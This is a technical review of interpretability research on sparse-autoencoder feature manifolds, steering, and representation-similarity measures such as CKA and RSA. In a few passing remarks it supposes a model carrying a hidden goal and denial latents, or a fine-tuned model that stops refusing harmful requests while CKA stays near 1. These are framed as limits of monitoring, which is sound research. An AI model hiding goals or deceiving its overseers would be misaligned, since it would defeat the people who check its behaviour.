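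J = ¼ ln(p₁₁p₀₀ / p₁₀p₀₁),

where p₁₁ is the share of inputs on which both are active, p₀₀ the share on which neither is, and the other two the shares on which just one is. Suppose each latent is active on 100 of 1,000 inputs. Chance alone would make them overlap on about 10. If they overlap on 50, J is 0.71. If they overlap on only one, as two latents for neighbouring parts of a curve might, J is −0.63. Both values suggest that the latents are related, so the method groups latents by the size of J and ignores its sign.

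With many latents, Jᵢⱼ is zero exactly when latents i and j are independent given the states of all the others. Covariance doesn't have this property. Latents for "Monday" and "cold" might be correlated only because weather forecasts often mention both, and a latent for weather forecasts would account for the link. (For Gaussian data, the inverse of the covariance matrix separates direct from indirect links in the same way, but SAE latents are far from Gaussian.)

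This step uses second-order statistics. The Ising model has the greatest entropy of all distributions that match the averages E[sᵢ] and E[sᵢsⱼ], meaning it assumes the least beyond them. The table of E[sᵢsⱼ] is an on-off version of the co-activation matrix. The two main views are therefore complementary here, because the SAE supplies individual latents and their second-order statistics show how to group them.

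Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring whether latents belong together, using three latents each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active when another is, separated the three groups most clearly. Cosine similarity between decoder directions failed, so the feature Gram matrix missed groups that co-activation revealed. This test covered only nine latents. Applied to an SAE with 32,768 latents, the method recovered known manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias, and found one that nobody had been looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several unrelated things make the couplings less distinct.

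### Why a sparsity penalty can split features

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer an explanation of why SAEs fragment features in the first place. Suppose a feature fills a sphere of radius t in d dimensions, and the SAE can use at most k latents at a time to represent it. To keep the error below ε everywhere, the dictionary needs at least

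C(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

latents when k is less than d, where C doesn't depend on ε. Once k reaches d, just d latents represent the feature exactly. For a circle, one latent at a time and an error of a tenth of the radius, each direction covers 5.7 degrees on either side. If strengths can be negative, it covers the opposite side of the circle too, so 16 directions are enough. Cutting the error to a hundredth of the radius raises the number to 158.

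Dalili and Mahdavi's main result is that a penalty on total strength makes the loss lower when an SAE uses one latent at a time than when it uses two. Take an activation of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular latents, and let the loss be half the squared error plus 0.1 times the total strength. With the two latents, the best strengths are 0.61 each and the loss is 0.131. With one latent that points straight at the activation, the best strength is 0.9 and the loss is 0.095. Adding in-between directions therefore lowers the loss, even though the two original latents already span the plane. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the true axes are not the best solution once the dictionary has a spare latent. Repeating the argument suggests that latents will fill the sphere until their number is proportional to (t/λ)^(d−1), where λ is the size of the penalty.

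The proof does not fully explain dilution in real SAEs. It constructs a path from the true axes to a lower loss, but the loss is flat at the start of that path, so training might not follow it. The proof also covers only SAEs that penalise total strength. Bhalla and colleagues observed dilution in TopK SAEs as well, which have no such penalty, so there must be other causes.

### Building groups into the autoencoder

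Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, the subspace-aware SAE, replaces each latent's single direction with a block of r directions. The encoder computes r numbers for each block, keeps the s blocks whose vectors of numbers have the largest norm, and sets the rest to zero. A penalty also shrinks any dimensions that a block doesn't need. Sparsity depends on the number of active blocks, so using both coordinates of a circle counts the same as using one.

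If r is at least d and the penalty is not too large, the best solution for a single feature provably puts all of it in one block. That block spans the leading eigenvectors of the feature's second-moment matrix, so learning a feature amounts to estimating a second-order statistic. The number of activations needed grows roughly with d², whereas covering the sphere with single directions takes a number that grows exponentially with d. The solution is unique only up to a rotation within the block, so only the block's subspace is meaningful, not its individual axes.

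The practical gains are mostly in reducing absorption, in which a broad latent fails to activate where a narrower one activates instead. On GPT-2, a subspace-aware SAE had an average absorption rate of 6.6%, compared with 37.2% for a standard SAE trained by others on twice as much text. On Mistral 7B, the rates were 18.3% and 24.0%. In a fairer comparison on GPT-2, with the same data and training budget for every design, absorption was 0.046 for the subspace-aware SAE and 0.114 for TopK, the best standard design. Automatic descriptions of their latents were about equally accurate, at 0.833 and 0.831.

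Engels and colleagues had found 35 latents for time in GPT-2: nine for days, 16 for months and ten for years. In the subspace-aware SAE, one block of six directions responds to days, months, years and seasons, and different kinds of time expression occupy different regions of the block's subspace. This description is much shorter, but when the block is active, a researcher knows only that the text mentions time. To learn which day or month it mentions, the researcher has to work out the geometry inside the block, which Dalili and Mahdavi say often takes manual inspection.

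Other researchers have developed similar designs. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) examines a design in which a whole circle of colours can switch on as a single unit. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) adds guidance from the objects in images, and describes a group that responds to baseball gloves.

### Steering along a manifold

If a curve is the right unit, moving an activation along it should change the model's behaviour more cleanly than moving it in a straight line. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested this on a task where they knew the right answer. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution. They call the model's implicit estimate of the mean and standard deviation a belief.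 When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a curve.

They trained a probe at each layer to tell nine values of the mean apart, which gave one probe vector wμ for each value. Accuracy rose from 0.87 at the lowest layer to 0.99 at the highest. The cosine similarities between these vectors form a Gram matrix,

Kμν = (wμ·wν) / (‖wμ‖‖wν‖),

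and its entries fall smoothly as the two means move apart. Probes for unrelated classes such as cats, dogs and horses would have no reason to show this pattern. A probe that separated 300 from 350 also worked less well on more distant pairs, so no single direction served for the whole range. The leading eigenvectors of K arrange the nine values along a curve of their own. This second curve describes how a probe can read the mean, which can differ from how the activations themselves are laid out.

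Sarfati and colleagues then tried to change the model's estimate from 300 to 500. To steer in a straight line, they subtracted the average activation for 300 from the average for 700 and added half the difference. The prediction's mean moved to 500, but its standard deviation grew well beyond 100. The midpoint of a straight line between two points on a curve lies off the curve, where the model's activations don't normally fall. Steering along a smooth curve fitted through the averages for all nine values moved the mean and kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. A similar method based on K and the probe vectors also kept the standard deviation steady, but only between about 300 and 500.

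This comparison favours the curve, because the curved method used the averages for nine values and the straight line used only two. A researcher who knows the average activation for 500 could reach it in one straight step by adding the difference between it and the average for 300. The manifold's advantage is that it shows which vector to add for a given target, including targets between the known averages.

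The results also raise a problem for the additive model. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one curve for the mean and another for the standard deviation, then added the curves to predict activations for other combinations of mean and standard deviation. The predictions did not match the real activations. In this case the unit would have to be a two-dimensional surface covering both quantities, and it is not clear in advance how many quantities a surface should cover.

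*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) extends the comparison to questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along the fitted manifold changed the model's answers along a path close to their natural one, while straight-line steering produced paths far from it. In the reverse test, a search for activations that would produce the natural path of answers found a path resembling the activation manifold. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that curved paths also worked better than straight ones on safety-related behaviours in two small models, and links the improvement to stronger curvature in the activations.

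### Sets of active latents

Another way to group latents is to take all those active on one input. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether these sets reflect meaning better than the activations do. They measured the similarity of two words by dividing the number of latents active for both by the number active for either. They used this measure to sort words into categories such as birds, and compared the result with human categories. Overlap between sets did no better than the cosine similarity of the activations, and often slightly worse. For most categories, it also had a correlation close to zero with human ratings of how typical each member is, for instance that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

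Bolik and colleagues next added adjectives to nouns. Because a yellow shovel is still a shovel, most of the latents active on "shovel" should stay active when "yellow" comes before it. In 200 sequences with up to five adjectives, between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents typically switched off, and the share rose as they added adjectives. This loss isn't inevitable. In a toy model with 70 known features, sufficiently wide SAEs combined latents almost as expected.

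In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the network. At the noun, around 80% of these had fallen to near their activation threshold, and few had become strongly negative. That suggests gradual weakening more than active suppression. Absorption could account for some of the losses, but SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed a similar pattern. The measure also counts a barely active latent the same as a strong one, so small changes in strength can look like large changes in the set of active latents.

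These results are evidence against reading the set of active latents as a list of an input's properties, but weaker evidence against groups that researchers find from co-activation over many inputs. In a diluted manifold, a small movement along the curve can change which latents are active, so the set for one input would be unstable even though the whole group was stable. Bolik and colleagues didn't test whether this explains their results.

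### The case for keeping individual latents

A supporter of individual features can accept most of this evidence and still use a list of latents to explain a network. Latents for cold weather and extreme heat describe the temperature curve much as words do, and someone who wants to know whether a text is about a heatwave needs only the latent for extreme heat. Goodfire agrees that methods based on directions remain useful if researchers keep their limitations in mind. Latents that reconstruct activations accurately also retain the geometry, so a researcher who needs the whole curve can recover it later.

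Groups also require choices that a list of latents doesn't. The designer of a subspace-aware SAE has to set the block size before knowing how many dimensions each feature needs. Someone who groups latents afterwards has to choose a measure of relatedness, a clustering algorithm and a test of whether the group is a manifold. In Bhalla and colleagues' comparison, whether the groups were visible depended on the measure. A group is therefore more convincing when it predicts something that its latents don't predict separately, such as the effect of moving an activation to a new point on the curve. The steering experiments provide such evidence for numbers, days and a few other ordered quantities. For a property such as deception, a researcher would first have to show that it varies along a curve.

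## What each kind of description leaves out

Researchers can only partly calculate a layer's features from its second-order statistics, or the statistics from a list of features, so the choice between the two descriptions is not just a matter of convenience. The information lost depends on which matrix or list they start from.

### Why covariance can't fix the directions

Suppose a layer has two coordinates and represents two independent features, one along each axis. Each feature has strength +1 on 5% of inputs, −1 on another 5% and 0 on the rest. Each has a variance of 0.1, so the covariance matrix is

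[[0.1, 0], [0, 0.1]].

If s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the features, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and y₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Each has variance (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1, and their covariance is (0.1 − 0.1)/2 = 0. The covariance matrix is the same as before, so we can't tell from it which axes are the feature directions.

The fourth moment, which is the average of the fourth power, can. It is 0.1 for s₁, while for y₁ it is

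E[(s₁ + s₂)⁴]/4 = (0.1 + 6 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.065.

The fourth moment along a direction at angle θ to the first feature is 0.1 − 0.035 sin²(2θ). It is largest along the two feature directions, so a search for the largest fourth moment would find them.

Sparse coding relies on the same kind of information. The total strength |s₁| + |s₂| averages 0.2 per input in the original axes and 0.27 in the rotated axes, because an input with one active feature has two non-zero coordinates after rotation. Both sets of axes reconstruct the activations perfectly, but a penalty on total strength favours the feature directions. If the strengths were Gaussian with equal variance, every direction would have the same distribution, and no statistic could distinguish the original axes from any others.

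In real layers the variance usually differs between directions, which makes the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix unique. They match the feature directions only if the features are uncorrelated and their directions are perpendicular. There are also at most d eigenvectors, so under superposition they can't include every feature.

The input Gram matrix contains much more information, because a researcher could factor it to get a rotated copy of the activations and run sparse coding on that copy. But the matrix can be larger than the activations. With 100,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, it has ten billion entries, while the activations have about 400 million. Researchers therefore usually report a summary such as a CKA score. Linear CKA depends only on covariances within and between the two networks being compared, so the score omits the higher-order information.

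### Privileged axes

Even the full input Gram matrix omits how the features align with individual neurons. This matters only if the neurons' axes are special. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) introduced a measure that pairs neurons in one network with similar neurons in another, so rotating one network's activations can change the result.

*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports such axes in brain recordings and in networks trained on natural images and sounds. The axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks. There would be no reason for arbitrary axes to match across separately trained networks. The paper's measures also distinguished brain models that standard similarity measures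 rated about equally.

The activation function is a likely cause of privileged axes. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* notes that artificial networks develop neurons selective for particular categories, even though those categories have no biological importance to them. It proposes that privileged axes help a network perform its task when the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

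*Contravariance Theory* proves that certain neurons in two ReLU networks must match if one invertible linear map relates the networks' inputs to a layer of ReLUs and another relates their inputs to the next layer. A ReLU neuron's output bends where its input crosses zero. A linear map can neither create nor remove a bend, so the bends must occur on the same inputs in both networks. Every neuron whose bend affects the next layer must therefore match a single neuron in the other network, up to scale. If a task requires at least 300 such neurons in a layer of 1,000, at least 30% of the layer's neurons must match. The exact theorem assumes that both linear relationships are exact, but in real networks they are only approximate.

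*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* shows that similarity scores can miss differences between networks. Its experiment used an extra training objective to change how neurons were organised in networks that classify handwritten digits. RSA and CKA scores did not change significantly, but the networks' decisions depended on different parts of the input.

The residual stream has no operation that acts on each coordinate separately in this way, but the optimiser can still favour some axes. Adam, a standard optimiser, divides the update to each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so on the first step every weight moves by about the same amount. If the gradient is (3, 4), plain gradient descent moves along the gradient, while Adam moves along (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves along the gradient too.

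In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) tested the effect in transformer attention. Attention scores depend on the product of two weight matrices, so rotating both together leaves the function unchanged. Singh trained pairs of networks that differed only by such a rotation. The paired networks stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged on the first step under Adam, and by the end of training with Adam their matrix products differed by 56%.

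Adam also seems to cause the extreme values in a few coordinates that can dominate similarity scores. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) traced these outliers to the way Adam tracks gradients and largely eliminated them by doing the calculation in a rotated basis. *S2D* (2026) cites evidence that the outliers can disappear without hurting performance. An axis can therefore be privileged without representing anything necessary for performance. Discarding the axes probably loses more for MLP neurons than for the residual stream.

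### Similarity scores under superposition

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out how superposition affects RSA and CKA. They assume that two networks represent the same n features in m dimensions, with m smaller than n. On input i, the features have the same strengths zᵢ in both networks but different directions, so the activations are W_a zᵢ and W_b zᵢ. The strengths are "white", meaning they have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated.

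Let G_a = W_aᵀW_a and G_b = W_bᵀW_b be the feature Gram matrices. The dot product of inputs i and j in the first network is zᵢᵀG_a zⱼ. With N inputs, the numerator of CKA is therefore

Σᵢⱼ (zᵢᵀG_a zⱼ)(zⱼᵀG_b zᵢ) = Σᵢ zᵢᵀG_a (Σⱼ zⱼzⱼᵀ) G_b zᵢ.

Because the strengths are white, the sum in brackets is close to N times the identity matrix when N is large. Averaging over i in the same way leaves N² times the sum of the products of matching entries in G_a and G_b. Treating the denominator likewise gives

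CKA ≈ Σ_kl (G_a)_kl (G_b)_kl / √(Σ_kl (G_a)²_kl × Σ_kl (G_b)²_kl).

This is the cosine similarity of the two feature Gram matrices. RSA approaches the same value if it correlates dot products instead of distances. The strengths no longer appear in the formula, so the score doesn't depend on how sparse the features are, even though sparsity is what makes the features recoverable.

A small example shows the effect. Two networks each represent four features in two dimensions. Network a places features 1 and 2 in opposite directions on one axis, and 3 and 4 in opposite directions on the other. Network b pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Both feature Gram matrices have four entries of 1 on the diagonal and four of −1 elsewhere, but the −1s are in different places. The products of matching entries add up to 4 and the squares to 8 for each matrix, so CKA is 0.5. If the strengths are never negative and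 paired features are rarely active together, a ReLU can recover nearly all of them from either network. (Positive strengths don't average zero, but CKA subtracts the mean.)

Liu and colleagues also calculated the score for random directions, drawing every entry of W_a and W_b independently from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. The numerator equals the sum of the squared entries of W_bW_aᵀ. This matrix has m² entries, and each squared entry averages n, so the total is m²n. The matching sum for W_aW_aᵀ is larger because each of its m diagonal entries has an average square of n² + 2n. Adding the m² − m other entries gives mn(m + n + 1). The score is therefore about

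m²n / mn(m + n + 1) = m/(m + n + 1).

For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, that is 100/1,101, or about 0.09. If ten features are active at a time, the compressed-sensing formula k ln(n/k) gives about 46 dimensions, which must still be multiplied by a constant, so both networks may well retain enough information to recover every feature. Liu and colleagues confirmed the predicted scores in simulations with between 2 and 64 active features.

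Part of the reduction comes from using Gaussian directions. The formula gives a score of about 0.5 even when m equals n, because random matrices stretch some dimensions more than others. If the directions were spread evenly, the expected score would be about m/n. That is 1 without compression and 0.1 for 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, so superposition accounts for almost all the reduction at that level of compression.

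### When sharing fewer features gives a higher score

Low scores would cause less trouble if they still ranked pairs of networks correctly. Liu and colleagues show that they may not. Suppose each network has 1,000 features, the networks share a fraction u of them, and they have m_a and m_b dimensions. For random directions, the same calculation gives

CKA ≈ u √(m_a m_b / ((m_a + 1,001)(m_b + 1,001))).

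In one simulated setting, each network has about 50 active features at a time. If one network has 450 dimensions, the other has 150, and they share every feature, the formula gives a CKA of 0.20. If both have 450 dimensions but share only 70% of their features, it gives 0.22. Someone using CKA to choose the pair with more features in common would therefore choose the wrong pair.

This rank inversion could also make wider models look more alike than they are. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models align better partly because they compress their features less. But the small-sample bias in CKA also grows with width, so researchers need to correct for it before attributing a trend to superposition.

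### Correlated features

Features in real data are correlated, so the sum in brackets in the CKA derivation is close to NC instead of N times the identity, where C is the covariance matrix of the strengths. The score then approaches the cosine similarity of C^½G_aC^½ and C^½G_bC^½, which can be higher or lower than the score for uncorrelated features. In the four-feature example, CKA rises from 0.5 to 0.76 if features 1 and 4, which neither network pairs, have a correlation of 0.5, and falls to 0.38 if features 1 and 2, which only network a pairs, have that correlation instead.

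*Dogs aren't Cars* reports that shared categories dominate CKA in vision models when the images span many of them. Two models can then score highly because both separate dogs from cars, even if they differ in which dogs they represent as similar. The models that aligned most closely had the lowest capacity of those tested.

Correlations also affect which directions networks learn, as in Stevinson and colleagues' classifiers, so independent random directions model some networks poorly. The 0.09 figure is therefore closer to a worst case for networks with the same features than to a prediction for two training runs of one model.

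### Comparing sparse latents instead

If superposition is responsible for low scores, comparing SAE latents instead of activations should raise them. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested this on pairs of toy networks that compressed 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Different seeds led to different arrangements of the same features. Using SAE latents sharply raised the soft-matching score for networks with 16 or 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because those networks had few features in common.

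Liu and colleagues found a similar recovery with 1,024 known features. SAEs trained only on the activations restored much of the lost alignment, as long as the networks had enough dimensions for compressed sensing to work. The researchers gave each SAE the correct numbers of latents and active features, which nobody knows for a real network.

Liu and colleagues also compared layers of DINO and CLIP, two families of vision model, on 50,000 images. For most pairs of layers, one model's latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But the test favoured the latents. The SAEs had been trained to reconstruct both models' activations from either model's latents, which is close to what the test measured. There were also twice as many latents as neurons, so the regression had more predictors to use.

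Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained a separate SAE for each of 30 representations, including some from language models. Using samples of 1,000 captioned images, they found each item's ten nearest neighbours in every representation and measured how much pairs of representations agreed on those neighbours. Agreement was usually higher for latents than for activations, especially between text and images. Between language models it was already very high, so it had little room to rise.

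When Bangachev and colleagues counted 100 neighbours instead of ten, agreement fell. They also declined to interpret CKA on latents, because the latents' strengths are mostly zero and never negative, which distorts CKA. Their results therefore support part of the theory of Liu and colleagues but don't show that latents restore the global similarities that CKA and RSA measure.

Bangachev and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the dot product of two activations into contributions from shared features, overlaps between different features, and noise. Suppose each input has 32 active features of equal strength and its activation has length 1. Each shared feature then adds 1/32, or about 0.031, to the dot product. If the features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, overlaps between different features typically add or subtract about 0.016 in total. Inputs that share ten features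 still stand out, but overlaps can change the order of inputs that share one feature or none. Two models with the same features can therefore give an input the same close neighbours but order more distant inputs differently.

Some disagreement may also reflect what the models have learned. Alignment between language models and text-embedding models rose steadily with the frequency of the words tested. Bangachev and colleagues attribute this to noisier representations of rare words. A low score on rare words could mean that at least one model has learned them poorly, and sparse coding can't restore a feature that a model never learned.

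### What a list of labelled latents omits

A complete list of directions and strengths determines all four second-order matrices, apart from the SAE's reconstruction error, but explanations written for people often consist of labels and examples instead.

In the four-feature example, both networks have the same labels and the same strengths on every input. But steering towards feature 1 lowers the reading of feature 2 in network a and of feature 3 in network b. If feature 2 represents honesty and feature 3 represents French, the side effect is worrying only in network a, and we can't tell this from the labels.

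Labels and activation rates also don't show which latents are active together. Suppose two latents are each active on 10% of inputs, with strength 1 when active, and their directions overlap by 0.5. When the first is active, the average reading along its direction is 1 if the second is never active at the same time, 1.05 if the two are independent, and 1.5 if they always coincide. The combination may matter more than either latent alone. For example, a latent for a hidden goal and one for denying things might each be harmless separately but suspicious when active together.

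A co-activation matrix records how often each pair of latents is active together, but it can miss patterns that involve three latents. Suppose two latents are each active on half of inputs, independently of each other, and a third is active when exactly one of them is. Every pair is active together on a quarter of inputs, just as if all three were independent. Finding the rule requires the activation strengths of all three latents on each input.

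### Dependence on the chosen metric

Lengths and angles in activation space also depend on the choice of metric. Cain uses the physics term "gauge freedom" for changes of coordinates that leave a network's predictions unchanged, such as the stretch in the earlier experiment. Applying an invertible matrix D to activations x and y changes their dot product from xᵀy to xᵀDᵀDy. In Cain's image classifiers, such a change replaced roughly two of each image's ten nearest neighbours.

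The feature Gram matrix changes in the same way. The feature directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular. Doubling the first coordinate changes them to (1.41, 0.71) and (1.41, −0.71) and raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.6. The overlap between features therefore depends on the coordinates as well as on the function the network computes.

If x = Wz, then Dx = (DW)z, so transforming the activations by D leaves the same features active with the same strengths. This is an advantage for the individual-feature view, but an SAE trained on the transformed activations might still learn different latents, because its squared error gives more weight to the dimensions that D has stretched.

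Cain suggests either using quantities that don't depend on the coordinates or fixing the coordinates by a rule. One rule is whitening, which rescales the activations until their second-moment matrix is the identity. Whitening leaves only rotations undetermined, and higher-order statistics can then pick out the feature directions, as in the first example. Like CCA, though, whitening gives small and possibly noisy components as much weight as large ones.

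Real networks also allow fewer changes of coordinates than Cain's argument might suggest, because the argument assumes that the next operation is linear. If the next operation is a ReLU, most changes of coordinates would alter the output. Transformers usually divide an activation by a measure of its size before passing it to a layer, and stretching changes that size unevenly across inputs. Rotations are still possible in transformers, but they preserve lengths and angles.

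Changing the metric can also change the classifier. In *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation*, Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues (2026) studied this with brain scans and recordings instead of network activations. They represented each person by a matrix of correlations between brain regions, image patches or electrodes, and trained classifiers to detect Alzheimer's disease or autism from the distances between matrices.

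They measured the distance between matrices in two ways. Frobenius distance is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues of their difference, and trace distance is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values. A difference with two eigenvalues of size 1 and one with eight of size 0.5 have the same Frobenius distance, but the second has twice the trace distance. Trace distance therefore gives more weight to differences spread over many directions.

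On functional brain scans, the classifiers had nearly the same AUROC, 0.709 with Frobenius distance and 0.718 with trace distance. Yet the two distances had fewer than four of each person's ten nearest neighbours in common, and the classifiers gave different labels to about 13% of people. To explain the decisions, Amoroso and colleagues suppressed one brain region at a time and measured the change in the classifier's score. The two rankings of regions correlated at 0.66. On structural scans, where the labels matched for 95% of people, the rankings of the patches that most distinguished patients from healthy people correlated at only 0.47.

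These differences come from a different source than those in Cain's experiment. Cain described one unchanged network in two coordinate systems, so a change in its neighbours doesn't show anything about how it makes predictions. Amoroso and colleagues trained a new classifier for each distance, so each explanation could be correct for its own classifier. The classifiers' equal accuracy doesn't show which explanation, if either, identifies the regions that the disease affects.

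## Whether matching geometry means matching behaviour

Two networks can have a CKA of exactly 1 and give opposite answers. So if a developer fine-tunes a model that refuses harmful requests, and CKA between its old and new activations is 0.99 at every layer, the new model might no longer refuse them.

### Same activations, opposite answers

Network A from the earlier example, whose first neuron depends on a statement's language and whose second depends on its truth, outputs 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones if its output neuron has weights (0, 1). A copy with the same hidden activations but output weights of (0, −1) gives the opposite output for every statement. RSA and CKA between their hidden layers are both 1, because the hidden layers are identical.

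Applying CKA to the outputs doesn't reveal the difference in behaviour. If y lists the first network's outputs, the copy's outputs are −y, and since (−y)(−y)ᵀ = yyᵀ, CKA between the outputs is also 1. Knowing that the output weights have stayed the same doesn't help either. If fine-tuning reverses the sign of the truth neuron, every distance and dot product between inputs stays the same, but the weights (0, 1) now give the wrong answer every time. The theorems on linear readouts guarantee only that suitable weights could read truth equally well from both networks, not that both networks use such weights.

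Geometry can also change while behaviour stays the same. Adding a third neuron to network A, with activations 3, −3, −3 and 3 on the four statements and an output weight of zero, leaves the outputs unchanged, but CKA between the old and new hidden layers is only 0.16. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows more generally that adding enough irrelevant noise to activations that occupy k dimensions lowers CKA with the original to the order of √(k/P), where P is the number of data points. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 data points, that is about 0.1.

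### Tests against measured function

These constructions show what is possible but not what happens in trained networks. Researchers had usually justified a similarity measure by listing the changes that shouldn't affect it, such as reordering the neurons. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed testing measures against the network's behaviour instead. They collected many versions of a representation and took the most accurate one as the reference. For every other version, they measured its distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy. A good measure should rank the versions in roughly the same order as the accuracy gap does.

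They tested CKA, the Procrustes distance and PWCCA (a weighted form of canonical correlation analysis) on versions of the language model BERT. The table gives the rank correlation between distance and accuracy gap.

| What varied | Accuracy on | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pretraining seed, layer | sentiment, by a probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| pretraining seed, deleted components | sentiment, by a probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
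| fine-tuning seed | misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| both seeds | antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| both seeds | numerical reasoning | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The correlations in the first two rows are high, but they concern what a probe can extract from a layer. The other rows concern the models' own answers on unusual inputs, which is closer to what a safety team wants to know. In the third row, 100 models had similar accuracy on ordinary data but ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentence pairs designed to mislead them. Ding and colleagues computed the distances from ordinary data alone, so the correlation in this row means that activations on ordinary data carried some information about failures on the misleading pairs. The correlation nearly disappeared when the pretraining seed varied too. It was also almost absent among 100 image classifiers tested on 19 kinds of corrupted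 picture, averaging 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes.

CKA did worst when the researchers deleted principal components, starting with the smallest. In BERT's last layer, they had to delete 97% of the components before the CKA distance exceeded the usual distance between two training seeds. By then, the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). The Procrustes distance crossed the same threshold after they had deleted about 85% of the components, when accuracy was 70%.

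The difference arises because CKA multiplies squared singular values, which gives the largest components even more weight. In the earlier example, where the second network had lost its small truth coordinate, the CKA distance is 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the squared Procrustes distance is 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 2. Both are small, but the squared Procrustes distance is about eight times as large relative to its scale.

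In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari, Horoi and colleagues altered the activations in several layers until CKA took values chosen in advance, while the networks' function hardly changed, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023). They also showed that CKA is sensitive to subset translations, which move the activations for some inputs and leave the rest in place.

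The subset can be as small as one input. Suppose 1,000 inputs have activations that vary equally in ten dimensions, with a typical length of about 3.2. Moving one activation 100 units in an eleventh dimension that the next layer doesn't use changes no outputs and leaves the other 999 activations where they were, but CKA falls from 1 to about 0.30. Ordinary training doesn't optimise for a particular CKA score, so the attacks provide little evidence of how often this happens by accident. They do show that a low score doesn't prove a model's behaviour has changed.

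The opposite error occurs in practice. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) studied image models that learn new classes in stages and forget old ones. It compared CKA with model stitching, in which researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and check whether the combination still works. For two training methods meant to limit forgetting, CKA showed only slight changes in the later layers' activations, but stitching showed a severe loss of function. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also found that CKA and stitching can disagree substantially, even when both use inputs chosen to reveal which differences a model ignores.

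### Predicting the effect of further training

A developer might also compare activations to predict how a model will respond to fine-tuning. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves that activations alone can't settle this. The proof concerns a network's last layer, which multiplies an activation a by a weight matrix to get a score for each label. Let e be the error, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. The gradient of the loss for one example is the product eaᵀ, so the dot product of two examples' gradients is

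(a·a′)(e·e′).

The activations determine only the first factor. Suppose two tasks use the same texts and the same network, but one has the labels "yes" and "no" and the other "true" and "false". If the network gives each of a task's two labels probability ½, a typical error is (−½, ½, 0, 0) in the first task and (0, 0, −½, ½) in the second. Their dot product is zero, so training on the two tasks changes different weights. Yet the activations are identical, so CKA is 1, as it is when we compare a task with itself. Any other measure that depends only on activations also gives the same value for both comparisons.

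Sweeney compares tasks by their Fisher matrices, which average the products of pairs of gradient entries. The cosine between two of these matrices is 0 for the tasks above and 1 for a task and itself, so it cannot be calculated from CKA. But the cosine is also 1 for two tasks that push every weight in exactly opposite directions, because reversing the sign of every gradient leaves the Fisher matrix unchanged.

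The theorem covers only the last layer of one network learning two tasks that share no labels. An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B relaxed the condition on labels. Every prompt ended with "The answer is", and only the answer words varied, for example "Yes" and "No" or "Correct" and "Wrong". The activation at that point can't depend on a word that comes later, so it was the same for every choice of words. Sweeney then fine-tuned the model on each choice and measured how much this helped with the others. Activation similarity identified the best source of training data 20% of the time, no better than chance. The Fisher comparison identified it 66.7% of the time, and a comparison of errors alone did so 72.2% of the time.

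Activations did much better on 100 naturally different kinds of text, identifying the best of 24 candidates 46.3% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the Fisher method and 4.2% for chance. They are a useful guide when the right answers vary along with the texts, but fine-tuning for safety can break that condition. If two datasets contain the same harmful requests, one followed by refusals and the other by compliance, the activations at the end of each request are identical before training, so comparing them can't show which dataset will make the model unsafe.

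### When the function determines the geometry

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much a simple network's hidden activations can vary without changing its output. Their network multiplies an input by two matrices in turn, so the second matrix can undo any invertible change to the hidden activations, as in Cain's experiment. Networks that solve a task perfectly can therefore have almost any hidden geometry. To illustrate this, they found a solution whose hidden activations form the shape of an elephant.

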